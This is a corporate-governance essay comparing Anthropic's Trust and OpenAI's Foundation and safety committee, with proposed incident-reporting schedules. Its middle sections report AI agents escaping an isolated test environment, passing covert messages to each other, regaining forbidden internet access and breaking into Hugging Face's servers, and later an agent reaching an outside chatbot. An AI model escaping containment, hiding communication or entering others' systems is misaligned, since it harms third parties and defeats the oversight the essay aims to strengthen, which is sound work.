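An ordinary trust's beneficiaries can sue trustees who neglect their duties. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so someone else must have the right to enforce it. As *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* points out, quoting Morley and colleagues, the Trust's agreement gives that right to Anthropic and to groups of shareholders who have held enough of its shares for long enough. Investors may therefore be able to sue if they think the trustees have neglected shareholders' returns. Nobody has a similar right on behalf of the public, whose interests were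 Anthropic's main reason for creating the Trust.

OpenAI made the opposite choice. In the October 2025 reorganisation, the Foundation received about 26% of the Group, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion, and a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if the Group's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. New investment since then will have reduced its percentage. Through the Foundation's grants, the stake gives the public a part of whatever OpenAI earns. It also gives the Foundation enough money to hire its own lawyers and engineers without asking the company's permission.

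But a body with that much stock could lose a lot of money by being cautious. If delaying a model cut the Group's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $13 billion at the 2025 valuation. That money would otherwise go to science and public health, so the stake would tempt even a conscientious director to think that a faster launch does more good. A foundation could reduce this conflict by steadily selling shares and investing the proceeds elsewhere, while keeping the separate shares that elect the directors.

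### What notice the electors receive

Anthropic must notify the Trust before it takes certain actions that could significantly change the company. Two examples in the charter that preceded the listing were transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares.

Trustees who are notified of a plan cannot veto it themselves. If they object, they have to persuade four directors to vote against it. If the directors refuse, the trustees must agree among themselves to remove them, find replacements, and possibly wait for an employee vote. That might be fast enough to stop a merger, which takes months, but probably not a transfer of model weights, which can take hours. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the Trust has the power to stop company decisions. If that power works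 through the directors, its value depends on how many days' notice the trustees get.

Anthropic says the Trust is not meant for such interventions. It does not expect trustees to interfere in ordinary commercial strategy, and it leaves major decisions about AI to the board. The Trust is meant to ensure that the people in charge have reason to test future models for catastrophic risks and protect them from theft, instead of putting speed first. On this view, the trustees' main job is to choose directors in calm times. That is a reasonable division of labour if those directors learn of an emergency in time and are willing to act.

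Trustees can also speak in public. Anthropic's (2026) *Public Benefit Report*, which the company plans to publish every year, ends with a commentary from the Trust. A critical commentary would embarrass the company, and trustees might agree on one more easily than on dismissing a director. The commentary would be a stronger check if trustees had a right to publish whenever they chose, without going through the company's report.

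### What the attorneys general required of OpenAI

In the United States, a state's attorney general supervises its charities. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation based in California, so it could not safely reorganise while either state objected. On 28 October 2025, after about a year of review, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection, and California's, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. OpenAI had first agreed to a set of conditions.

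| Main conditions | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| The Foundation alone appoints the Group's directors, and can remove them | Investors taking control of the board |
| On safety and security issues, the Group's directors consider only the mission | Shareholders' returns outweighing safety |
| The SSC remains a committee of the Foundation and can require precautions, up to halting a release | A board that is too eager to launch |
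| The SSC's chair does not sit on the Group's board but can observe its meetings | Overseers who are either conflicted or uninformed |
| Within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including that chair, do not sit on the Group's board | Two boards with the same members |
| The attorneys general receive advance notice of significant changes in governance | Quiet removal of the other safeguards |

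The deadline for the fifth condition was late October 2026. Christiano's appointment, about a month earlier, appears to have given the Foundation the second separate director it needed. If the rest of the Foundation's directors sit on both boards, Kolter and Christiano can question a decision but would still need votes from those directors to reverse it.

The rule about the mission departs furthest from the usual duty of a PBC's directors to balance interests. In July 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery applied the balancing duty to a change of control for the first time, according to Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026). Two large lenders had gained control of MPower Financing, a PBC, and shareholders sued the directors who evaluated the deal. The court dismissed the case and held that directors of a PBC need not get the highest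 price when they sell the company. It left open whether judges might review such sales more closely than other decisions.

Under that ruling, Anthropic's directors could probably refuse a very generous takeover offer for the public's sake. They could also give considerable weight to the money. At OpenAI, a director deciding whether a model is safe enough to release is not allowed to consider the revenue lost by delaying it. Suppose an eight-week delay would cost $2 billion and slightly reduce the chance of a serious accident. Anthropic's directors can weigh the cost against the reduced risk, while OpenAI's should consider only whether the delay serves the mission.

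In practice the difference may be smaller. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director who wants to launch can argue that doing so serves the mission because the company must stay ahead of less careful rivals or needs revenue to pay for safety research. Someone also has to decide which questions count as safety issues, and whoever writes the agenda could treat a launch date as either a safety matter or a commercial one.

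The SSC has a more concrete power. It can halt a release without the agreement of the Group's board, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. At Anthropic, nobody outside management and the board has a comparable power. The usefulness of the SSC's power depends on how much the committee knows about what the company is about to release. In 2025, most SSC members also sat on the Group's board.

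### Who can abolish the arrangement

In 2023 Anthropic described three ways to change the Trust. The trustees could agree on a change with the board, they could agree on one with the other shareholders, or a large enough supermajority of shareholders could impose one without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called the supermajority route a "failsafe" and explained that such designs are rarely right at the first attempt. The required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained power.

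Anthropic did not say how large the supermajority was. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders might therefore be able to override the trustees quite easily, and that outsiders could not check. On 7 October 2026, loops complained that the trust agreement was still secret and suspected that a private voting agreement might limit whom the Trust could appoint. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement as an exhibit to its registration statement, according to Rijo.

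According to 凤凰网, the Trust continues until 85% of ordinary shareholders vote to end it, or until it decides to withdraw with the board's approval. If the 85% applies only to Class A shares, the founders, who hold about 15% of that class, can almost block a vote by themselves, but they will hold only about 3% after giving away four-fifths of their shares. If Class N shares also count, Amazon and Google could block a vote together, since they own about 28% of the company. If the rule requires 85% of all shares, those not voted would count against abolition. With owners of 88% voting, about 97% of the votes cast would have to favour it.

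Critics were right to doubt the safeguard when nobody could inspect it. The threshold has since been published, and it resolves most of their criticism, because a hostile bidder or an angry hedge fund has almost no chance of removing the Trust without its consent.

The trustees' own consent is the weaker safeguard. If simple majorities are enough, seven people (three of the four current trustees and four of the seven directors) could end the Trust. They would be under the most pressure to do so after the Trust had made an expensive decision. Requiring them to announce the plan a year before it took effect would make ending the Trust harder.

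The Trust has no end date, unlike the founders' voting share. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes this as a plan for long after Anthropic's leaders leave. The trustees would then be the only strong counterweight to shareholders with an ordinary financial interest.

OpenAI's arrangement can end differently. Under Delaware law, a company normally cannot take away the special powers of one class of shares unless the holders of that class vote for the change. The Foundation holds the Class N shares, so it would have to agree to give up its own power. Most of the people deciding would also be directors of the Group, and they might have reasons to agree.

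The OpenAI Foundation would be most likely to give up some of its powers if OpenAI listed on a stock market. Listing does not itself cancel a special class of shares, and Anthropic's Class T share remained intact when Anthropic listed. But the Foundation's powers might not survive in full, because they depend on what it agrees to at the time. New investors might pay more for shares in a company that no charity controls. If they paid 5% more, a $130 billion stake would gain $6.5 billion, which the Foundation could spend on its charitable work.

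The attorneys general would get advance notice of such a change and could object or sue. But the notice requirement does not itself prohibit the change, and both attorneys general are elected, so a future one may care less about OpenAI than Bonta and Jennings did. The terms worth checking in an OpenAI prospectus are an expiry date on the Class N shares, a new way to remove directors, and any change to the SSC's power over releases.

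### How each design could fail

In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asks who can say no when commercial pressure conflicts with Anthropic's mission. Who can do so depends on what has gone wrong.

| Failure | Anthropic's Trust | OpenAI's Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| The electors are captured | Trustees own nothing, but three who agree could soon choose all the others | Most directors also sit on the Group's board, and the Foundation gains when the Group's value rises |
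| They are uninformed | Trustees are outsiders who receive notice of certain actions and can request information | Directors who sit on both boards see the Group's papers; its two separate directors can observe |
| They are too slow | They must persuade or replace directors, and left one seat empty for over five months | The SSC can halt a release directly |
| Someone removes their power | 85% of ordinary shareholders, or the trustees with the board's approval | The Foundation itself, after notice to the attorneys general |

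Capture is the greater danger at OpenAI, and ignorance and delay are the greater dangers at Anthropic. The difference comes largely from whether the people who choose the directors also sit on the company's board. Those who do learn what the company knows, but they also approve its plans and come to share its view of them, while those who stay outside keep their independence but depend on what others tell them. There is therefore a good reason for OpenAI's boards to overlap, because a Foundation made up only of outsiders could resemble the board of 2022, which learned of ChatGPT from Twitter. Having observers such as Kolter and Christiano is an attempt to get the information without the conflict, and OpenAI would do better with four or five of them than with two.

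OpenAI's rules offer stronger protection against a dangerous model due for release next week, because one committee can stop the release. Anthropic's trustees are better placed to replace a chief executive who has misled the board, because they do not work with him or share in the profits, and he has no vote in choosing them. They would still need four reliable directors, and perhaps the employees' support.

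Plover could combine the two designs. Its charity would stay entirely outside the company, hold no shares that pay a dividend, and have a small technical committee whose members attend every board meeting and can halt a release for 60 days. The board could end the halt early only by satisfying the committee, and the charity could use the 60 days to replace directors. If one of the charity's board seats were empty, the charity's other director would cast that seat's vote until the charity filled it. The charity would still rely on Plover's officers to show its committee any worrying test results.

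## Getting safety information to the board

Plover's charity could have a committee with the power to halt a release for 60 days, but the committee will not use that power if nobody tells it about the poison test. Delaware law gives directors a right to look for such results themselves and a duty to set up a system for reporting bad news to them. The right is broad but slow to exercise, and the duty is easy to satisfy, so a company that wants its board to hear about danger within hours has to create its own reporting procedure.

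### What a director can demand to see

If the officers refuse a director's request for company records that bear on her job, she can sue in the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), that court called a director's right to information "essentially unfettered" and held that it covers most of the company's legal advice. The main exceptions are advice to a special committee that excludes her and advice the company took after she had openly become its opponent. A Plover director could therefore read the raw results of the poison test, the engineers' messages about it and, usually, the lawyers' opinion on whether to disclose it.

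A director has to know that a test exists before she can ask for it, and a lawsuit over access usually takes weeks or months. Only directors have this right, so Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who are only observers on OpenAI Group's board, cannot use it. They depend on what OpenAI has agreed to show them, as Anthropic's trustees depend on their agreement with Anthropic. A company that relies on observers or trustees should give them the same right by contract, with a deadline of perhaps 48 hours for each request and permission to bring an expert.

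### The duty to set up a reporting system

In the 1990s Caremark, a health-care company, paid about $250 million over allegations that it had illegally rewarded doctors for referring patients. Its shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. Delaware's Court of Chancery approved a settlement in 1996 and wrote that directors have a duty to try in good faith to set up an information and reporting system. The state's Supreme Court adopted this duty ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter*. Directors breach it if they make no real effort to set up such a system, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. Either breach counts as disloyalty, so the company's charter cannot shield directors from damages.

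*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company that made only ice cream. In 2015 listeria in its products killed three people. Blue Bell recalled everything it had sold, closed its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers. According to the shareholders' complaint, managers had received repeated positive tests for the bacteria in earlier years, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject, and no rule requiring managers to report such results. Blue Bell replied that it had safety manuals, government inspections and outside auditors. The Delaware Supreme Court answered that these operated at management level and did not show that the board had tried to oversee food safety, which the court called "mission critical". It let the case go ahead, and the defendants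 later settled for $60 million.

The Boeing case followed two crashes of the 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that safety was not a regular item at board meetings, and that employees' safety complaints had no way of reaching the directors. They also alleged that after the first crash, the board accepted management's assurances and treated the crash largely as a publicity problem. In 2021 the Court of Chancery allowed the claim against the directors to proceed. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

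Neither case reached trial, so no court found the allegations true. Such claims rarely get even that far. The 1996 opinion called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff, because plaintiffs must offer specific facts suggesting bad faith before they can question any witnesses. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a similar claim against directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to break into its customers' networks. The full board had allegedly not discussed cybersecurity in the two years before the attack. The court saw poor oversight but no bad faith, and noted that the directors had not let the company break the law.

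A frontier AI company may face a stricter version of this, because more of its safety work is now legally required. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical assessment of OpenAI by lawyers and advocates at two nonprofit groups, notes that a company can be penalized under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, for breaking its published safety framework. Directors who learned of such a breach and ignored it would resemble Boeing's directors more than SolarWinds's.

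The duty has also applied to officers since 2023, when the Court of Chancery held in a case about McDonald's that they must report serious warning signs upwards. Even so, a board that forms a safety committee, gives it an agenda and keeps minutes has probably done enough to avoid liability. Liability depends on whether the directors tried, so a reporting system can meet the legal standard even if warnings reach the board weeks too late.

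### How the SSC has delayed releases

The SSC can halt a release. Its chair, Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions it had asked for more data before its final review, and the wait had delayed the release. According to Not For Private Gain, he added that the company had not pushed back.

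These safety outcomes are among the few that anyone can connect to a particular control right. In the testimony that the critics quote, Kolter did not name the models or say how long the delays lasted, so it is hard to tell whether they were trivial or cost OpenAI substantial revenue. The company may have complied without resistance because it respects its overseers, or because the requests cost it little.

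A director who asks an ordinary question may wait months for an answer, because the officers lose nothing by being slow. The SSC gets better information because, by default, a release waits until it finishes its review, which gives the officers a strong reason to answer quickly and in full.

That incentive exists only when somebody wants to release something. OpenAI's most serious incident in the summer of 2026 involved a research model that it never planned to release.

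### The warnings before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The models ran as agents, which can take actions with software tools, in an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its production servers and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

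| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | Who saw it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent exchanging messages it should not have been able to send, and cases of forbidden internet access | An internal team | The activity continued |
| 27 June | An alert about unusual network activity, which they traced to a cybersecurity test | On-call responders | They advised that the test did not have to stop |
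| 5 July | Signs that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal service | Incident responders and the leaders in charge of them | They took the service offline and rebuilt it, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials | Security staff | They began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the attack to its models on 20 July, told Hugging Face, and disclosed the link publicly the next day.

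The late-May observation came about six weeks before the break-in, and the June alert two weeks before. The June responders recognised that the agents were using an internal service to leave each other messages. But on 5 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the messages or understand why they mattered. They fixed what looked like an ordinary security fault and let the tests resume, and four days later the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

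So the warnings failed to reach other teams at about the same level, as well as people higher up. One group had the May observation, another had the June alert, and the people who decided in July had the evidence of a compromised service. Anyone who had seen all three would probably have kept the tests closed. OpenAI accepts part of this criticism in its two accounts of 26 August. In the technical report it concedes that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the shorter public account that they "should have".

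The public does not know whether anyone told the SSC before the break-in, and Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose this. The technical report's list of key events includes no notice to the committee, but the list covers technical events and might omit one. The stronger reason to doubt that the committee was told is that the leaders running the response did not understand the problem themselves, so they could hardly have explained it. In July, when the committee could learn of the incident from the news, OpenAI's first public notice promised a review "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee" (OpenAI, 2026).

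OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT from Twitter in 2022, under a chief executive who did not keep them informed. The evidence in 2026 points to a more ordinary failure, in which the executives may not have had the information either. Replacing an evasive chief executive would fix the first problem but not the second.

A release review would not have caught the problem, because the research model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face breach was for internal use only. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules on reporting AI incidents may not cover such a model. OpenAI's own rules also cover internal models unevenly. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires safeguards during development for the most dangerous models, whether or not the company plans to release them. Critics read the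 *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote in May 2026 to comply with California and EU rules, as applying mostly to models used outside the company.

### Who interprets the warnings for the committee

If the team that noticed the agents' messages in May had written to the SSC that day, the note would have described a few odd files in an internal software service. A professor or retired executive reading it between other commitments could not easily tell whether the files were a curiosity or an emergency, and would need someone who could look at the logs.

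Not For Private Gain argues that the committee has nobody of this kind. Its members are part-time directors. By September 2026 the critics had found no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although the Foundation had hired people to make grants. The 2025 agreements with the attorneys general require the company to give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs. The contract that is supposed to provide them is not public, so the critics marked this obligation as only "potentially noncompliant".

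OpenAI's closest thing to an answer is Bret Taylor's testimony at the trial in May. A lawyer asked him whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, and he indicated that it did not. In his account the company does the research and "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". That division of labour is reasonable for research, since a second laboratory inside the Foundation would be expensive and duplicate the first, but it does not address the critics' complaint. The SSC needs people to check the company's work even if it does no research of its own. It could borrow the company's engineers, but they would be reporting on their own managers.

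Christiano's arrival on the SSC in September is an improvement, because he can read a technical report without help and knows which questions to ask. But he is only one part-time expert and cannot follow thousands of test runs.

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work by subject. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Even by OpenAI's account, most of what the SSC hears about those risks may pass through one executive. If Jain is diligent, this gives the committee a single coherent picture, but the committee should still be able to talk to the people below her without asking permission.

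### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was slowing down because of the incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the framework's highest level of cyber capability. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned training run, which restarted on 28 August, according to Not For Private Gain.

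The other pause began on 20 September, after an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its isolation. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese summary of OpenAI's account, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began looking into it three minutes later, and the company stopped the job two and a half hours after that. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated.

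In July, agents had regained forbidden internet access 11 days before the alert that led to a shutdown. In September, the same kind of event took 15 minutes to detect. OpenAI's monitors that read models' written reasoning did not run on the July tests, and the company now requires them for comparable work. The September pause is also better evidence of a working internal system than the August pause, because OpenAI was already under heavy public criticism in August. It is unclear whether the SSC asked for either pause.

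The two and a half hours are less impressive. OpenAI announced a rule in August that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Either the September alert was not rated among the most severe, or the responders missed the target. OpenAI has since built a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That removes delay in carrying out the order, but it will help little if most of the two and a half hours was spent deciding to give it.

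OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the current system. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of safety leaders, may check the decisions, and the SSC oversees them. If the central stopping system fails, research models stop producing output, so the default is again to wait. The added review before staff use matters most for the board, because it applies to internal models. It would not have stopped the Hugging Face agents, however, because they were still at the research stage.

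Several other changes could give the SSC information that the chief executive does not control:

- Since September any employee may flag an incident for public disclosure. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report a target of six business days for simple cases and 12 for those needing a small investigation.
- OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from September, argues that the company should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning.
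- In November four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, began a pilot described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in which they evaluate models and safeguards on site.

None of these automatically reaches the committee. An employee who thinks the company should publish an incident and loses the argument can appeal to senior leadership, and 日本時事新聞 reports that the SAG settles disagreements about disclosure. OpenAI could easily add a rule that the SSC receives every incident on the day an employee flags it, every safety document in full, and the outside assessors' findings before management edits them. Some staff already turn to the committee when other routes fail, as Korbak, Wang and Balesni did in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter they wrote after OpenAI dismissed them in October.

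OpenAI must also publish a yearly report on progress towards its mission. It had not published one by September 2026, and the first was due around the end of October. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to cover when the SSC has used its powers, how the company informed the committee of incidents, and how many staff and how much money the committee has. These are the right details to look for, because a report that only described the committee's importance would leave outsiders no better informed.

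Government investigators may get the answer sooner, because they can require companies to hand over the emails that show who told whom. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' review of the year since the restructuring, notes that California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face incident and that the Federal Trade Commission demanded safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

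### What Anthropic must send to its board and trustees

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, assigns one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, to make sure the company follows it. Under the May 2025 version, the chief executive and this officer decided whether a new model's safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead, they had to send the board and the Trust their decision, the capability report behind it, and any feedback from staff and outside experts.

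The officer also had to update the board regularly on substantial breaches of the policy and on overall trends. Staff could report suspected breaches anonymously, and complaints about the officer's conduct could go to one or more directors. Anthropic has since revised the policy, most heavily in February 2026, when it rebuilt the policy around risk reports that it publishes every few months. A trustee should check that the current policy still gives her the underlying evidence before a release, because a published report may leave out the most sensitive findings.

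The 2025 rule was better in one respect than anything OpenAI has published about the SSC. It named the documents and included dissenting feedback, which officers are tempted to leave out of a summary. But Anthropic's trustees cannot halt a release themselves, and they have little technical expertise, so they need staff at least as much as the SSC does.

The 2025 rule also failed to cover events that happen long before a release. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Not For Private Gain attributes them to an environment that someone had accidentally left open and describes OpenAI's incident as more serious. Such an accident might not breach the safety policy, in which case a duty to report breaches would not bring it to the board. Anthropic and OpenAI would both do better to require a report whenever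 a model gets into someone else's systems, even if nobody broke a rule.

### Designing the route to the board

The OpenAI staff who responded to the incident on 27 June had the facts but misjudged their importance. A rule requiring staff to report "serious" incidents would have failed, because they did not think this one was serious. It is safer to list specific events that even a tired engineer can recognise, such as a model reaching the internet without permission.

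| Event | Deadline | Who must hear |
|---|---|---|
| A model leaves its permitted environment, gains access it should not have, or touches another organisation's systems | 2 hours | Committee chair and the committee's own staff |
| Someone closes a severe alert without stopping the activity | 24 hours | The committee's own staff |
| A model passes a dangerous-capability threshold, or a team skips or shortens a required test | 2 days | The whole committee |
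| Totals of alerts, response times and unresolved disagreements | Monthly | The committee, with a summary for the full board |

The rule about closed alerts would have mattered most in June. Responders can still use their judgement, but someone else looks at their decisions the next day.

If a warning has to pass through four managers, and each independently has a 90% chance of passing it on, it reaches the board 66% of the time. At 80% each, it gets there only 41% of the time, even though nobody is behaving badly. Adding a second, independent route with the same odds raises the 66% to 88%. In practice the gain will be smaller, because whatever makes one manager dismiss a warning may also influence another, so the two routes tend to fail together. Automatically copying the warning to the board is better than either route, and the engineer who raised it doesn't have to go over her manager's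 head.

The deadline for reporting a safety problem to the board should depend on how soon the harm could become irreversible. The agents went from first accessing Hugging Face's secrets to downloading its private code in less than two days, so even weekly meetings would have been too slow. In cases like this, the person closest to the run has to be able to stop it before explaining why, and the committee then decides whether to restart it.

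Two or three full-time technical staff would probably be enough to interpret safety information for Plover's committee, and perhaps ten for a company like OpenAI. They should answer only to the committee, which should hire them and set their pay, and they need access to the logs and the alert system. At $1 million a year each, ten people would cost $10 million a year, less than 0.01% of the $130 billion stake the Foundation received in 2025.

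A board that receives more information may also frighten people into withholding some of it, as Adams and Ferreira's model of friendly boards predicts. Automatic reports reduce that danger, because nobody has to choose to send them. It also helps if the committee treats early reports as good work even when they turn out to be false alarms. Directors have a legal reason to avoid written warnings. Shareholders can often obtain board minutes and papers, and a director who did nothing after a written warning is in a worse position than one who received a vague oral briefing. Some lawyers may therefore prefer oral briefings. *Marchand* is a good argument against that preference, because the shareholders got their case started by pointing to minutes that did not mention the tests.

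### A reporting schedule for one incident

The following schedule is illustrative, and no company is known to use it. At 2 a.m. on a Tuesday, while Plover is testing an unreleased model, a monitor detects that the model has reached the internet. The charity's safety committee has two technical staff of its own.

| Time since the alert | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes | The system pages the on-call engineer and, at the same moment, the committee's duty officer |
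| 30 minutes | Unless the engineer has shown that the alert is false, she stops the run. She needs nobody's permission |
| 1 hour | She tells the head of safety and the chief executive, and locks the logs so that nobody can alter them |
| 2 hours | The duty officer sends the committee chair one page on what they know, what they do not know, what has stopped and what is still running. Managers receive a copy but cannot edit it |
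| 4 hours | Staff stop other runs of the same model and search the last 90 days of alerts, including closed ones, for anything similar |
| 6 hours | If the logs suggest that the model entered another organisation's systems, Plover warns that organisation, even if it is not yet certain |
| 12 hours | The committee meets by video, hears from the engineer without her managers present, and decides who will investigate |
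| 24 hours | The full board and the charity receive a written report. If anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, California law requires Plover to have told the authorities by now |
| 72 hours | Management reports on the cause. The committee's staff give a separate opinion based on the raw logs |
| 7 days | The committee votes on whether to restart. If it does not vote, the run stays off |
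| 15 days | The latest date for reporting a "critical safety incident" to California under SB 53, if this counts as one |

The search at four hours is there because of what happened at OpenAI. On 5 July it would have found the alert of 27 June and perhaps the observation from May, and the people deciding whether to resume the tests would have seen all three. The vote at seven days would have kept the tests paused until at least 12 July, a day after the break-in began, unless the committee had been satisfied earlier.

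The schedule will sometimes stop runs unnecessarily. If Plover has ten severe alerts a month and nine are false, it may stop nine runs a month without need, at a cost of perhaps $50,000 each, or $5.4 million a year. The engineers will complain, and the chief executive will ask to extend the 30 minutes to three hours. The committee should make that decision itself, and should review the record of past alerts before agreeing.

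## Giving investors information without control

Under Plover's incident schedule, alerts go to the safety committee, the charity, any organisation the model has entered and, if someone is in danger, the authorities. The schedule leaves out the investors, although they own most of the company and could lose everything they invested. Whether to add them depends partly on who they are. At the largest AI companies, the biggest investors are often also suppliers or rivals, and they can learn more through their contracts than an ordinary shareholder would.

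### What a private investor learns

Investors in a private company get most of their information by contract. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the trade body for American venture capital firms, publishes model contracts that lawyers adapt to each deal. Large investors in AI companies can negotiate their own terms, but these contracts show what lawyers treat as normal.

NVCA's *Investors' Rights Agreement* (2025) reserves most information rights for "Major Investors", who own at least the number of shares that the parties specify.

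| Right | What the investor gets | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Yearly and quarterly accounts, sometimes monthly ones, and the approved budget | The company may stop sending them shortly before it files to list |
| Inspection | Visits, access to the books and talks with officers | The company may withhold anything it reasonably considers confidential |
| Observer seat, if negotiated | Board meetings and the directors' papers, without a vote | The company may exclude the observer to protect secrets, legal advice or its competitive position |

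A smaller investor can ask once a quarter how many shares of each class exist, which lets her work out what percentage she owns. If Plover set the threshold at one million shares, someone with 900,000 would learn little else.

Investors may also have consent rights, which let them veto particular decisions. The law firm Nixon Peabody lists these "protective provisions" among the usual parts of an investor agreement, though companies often put them in the charter. The provisions typically let investors block a sale of the company or the creation of shares that would be paid before theirs.

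An investor with all these rights could still miss Plover's poison test. The accounts would not mention it, and the company could withhold the result as confidential during an inspection. An observer would see it only if it reached the board, and the directors could ask her to leave the room first. The NVCA model also lists policies a company should adopt, including ones on bribery, harassment and cybersecurity, but none on AI safety. Its cybersecurity clause requires the company to protect its own data and systems, but not to protect other people from its models.

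If the investor did find out, the contract would let her use the confidential information only to monitor her investment or make decisions about it. She could share it with a possible buyer of her shares who agreed to keep it secret, but she could not share it to warn people in danger unless a law required her to.

The model agreement includes an optional clause that requires the company to tell investors promptly about any enforcement action over bribery. A similar clause for serious safety incidents would be worth adding and quick to draft.

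### Inspecting the books

Shareholders also have the right to inspect company records under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law. This right has helped expose safety failures. The shareholders in the Blue Bell and Boeing cases used it to obtain the board records on which they based their claims.

Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. Until then the statute did not define "books and records", and courts sometimes ordered companies to hand over emails. The state's Supreme Court did so in 2019 in a case against Palantir, a data-analysis company that had conducted some of its business informally by email. The amendment introduced the present fixed list of formal records. A shareholder who wants anything more must show a compelling need and prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the extra records are essential to her purpose. If a company never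 kept minutes, a court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent.

Plover's private investors may be unable to inspect even a slide about the poison test in the directors' papers, although the list covers those papers. Under the NVCA model, every investor waives its section 220 inspection rights until the company goes public. The drafters reason that major investors have contractual rights instead and that smaller ones mainly need to know what percentage of the company they own.

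### What listing changes

The waiver and the contractual rights to accounts, inspection and an observer seat all end when the company lists. After that, investors rely on section 220 and the company's public disclosures. A listed company must publish its accounts and important contracts, describe its main risks and report certain major events.

Most of these duties depend on whether information is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. American courts weigh the probability of an event that may never happen against its size. Suppose a test suggests a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that would cost a $1.4 trillion company $100 billion and cost the public $1 trillion. The expected loss to shareholders is $100 million, or 0.007% of the company's value. A lawyer could plausibly advise that the company need not disclose the test result, although courts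 do not decide materiality by arithmetic alone. The public's expected loss is ten times as large, but it counts only to the extent that it hurts the company through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers.

In 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a more specific rule for cybersecurity. A listed company must report an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The rule concerns the company's own systems and data. Not For Private Gain notes that agents in the Hugging Face incident also read hundreds of OpenAI's stored credentials. A listed OpenAI might have had to report that part of the incident. The harm to Hugging Face would have mattered mainly through its effect on OpenAI's costs and reputation.

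Going public also makes it harder for a company to brief a few trusted investors. If it tells a fund something material, it must generally tell everyone, unless the fund agrees to keep it secret. A fund that agrees cannot normally trade on what it knows, so many funds would prefer not to hear it.

### Microsoft's observer seat

Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 agreements with OpenAI let Microsoft appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements dropped the right. After the crisis at OpenAI that November, Microsoft received the right to appoint a non-voting observer. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation of the partnership in December 2023, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began a study of it and two similar partnerships the next month. Microsoft gave up its observer seat in July 2024, after about seven months.

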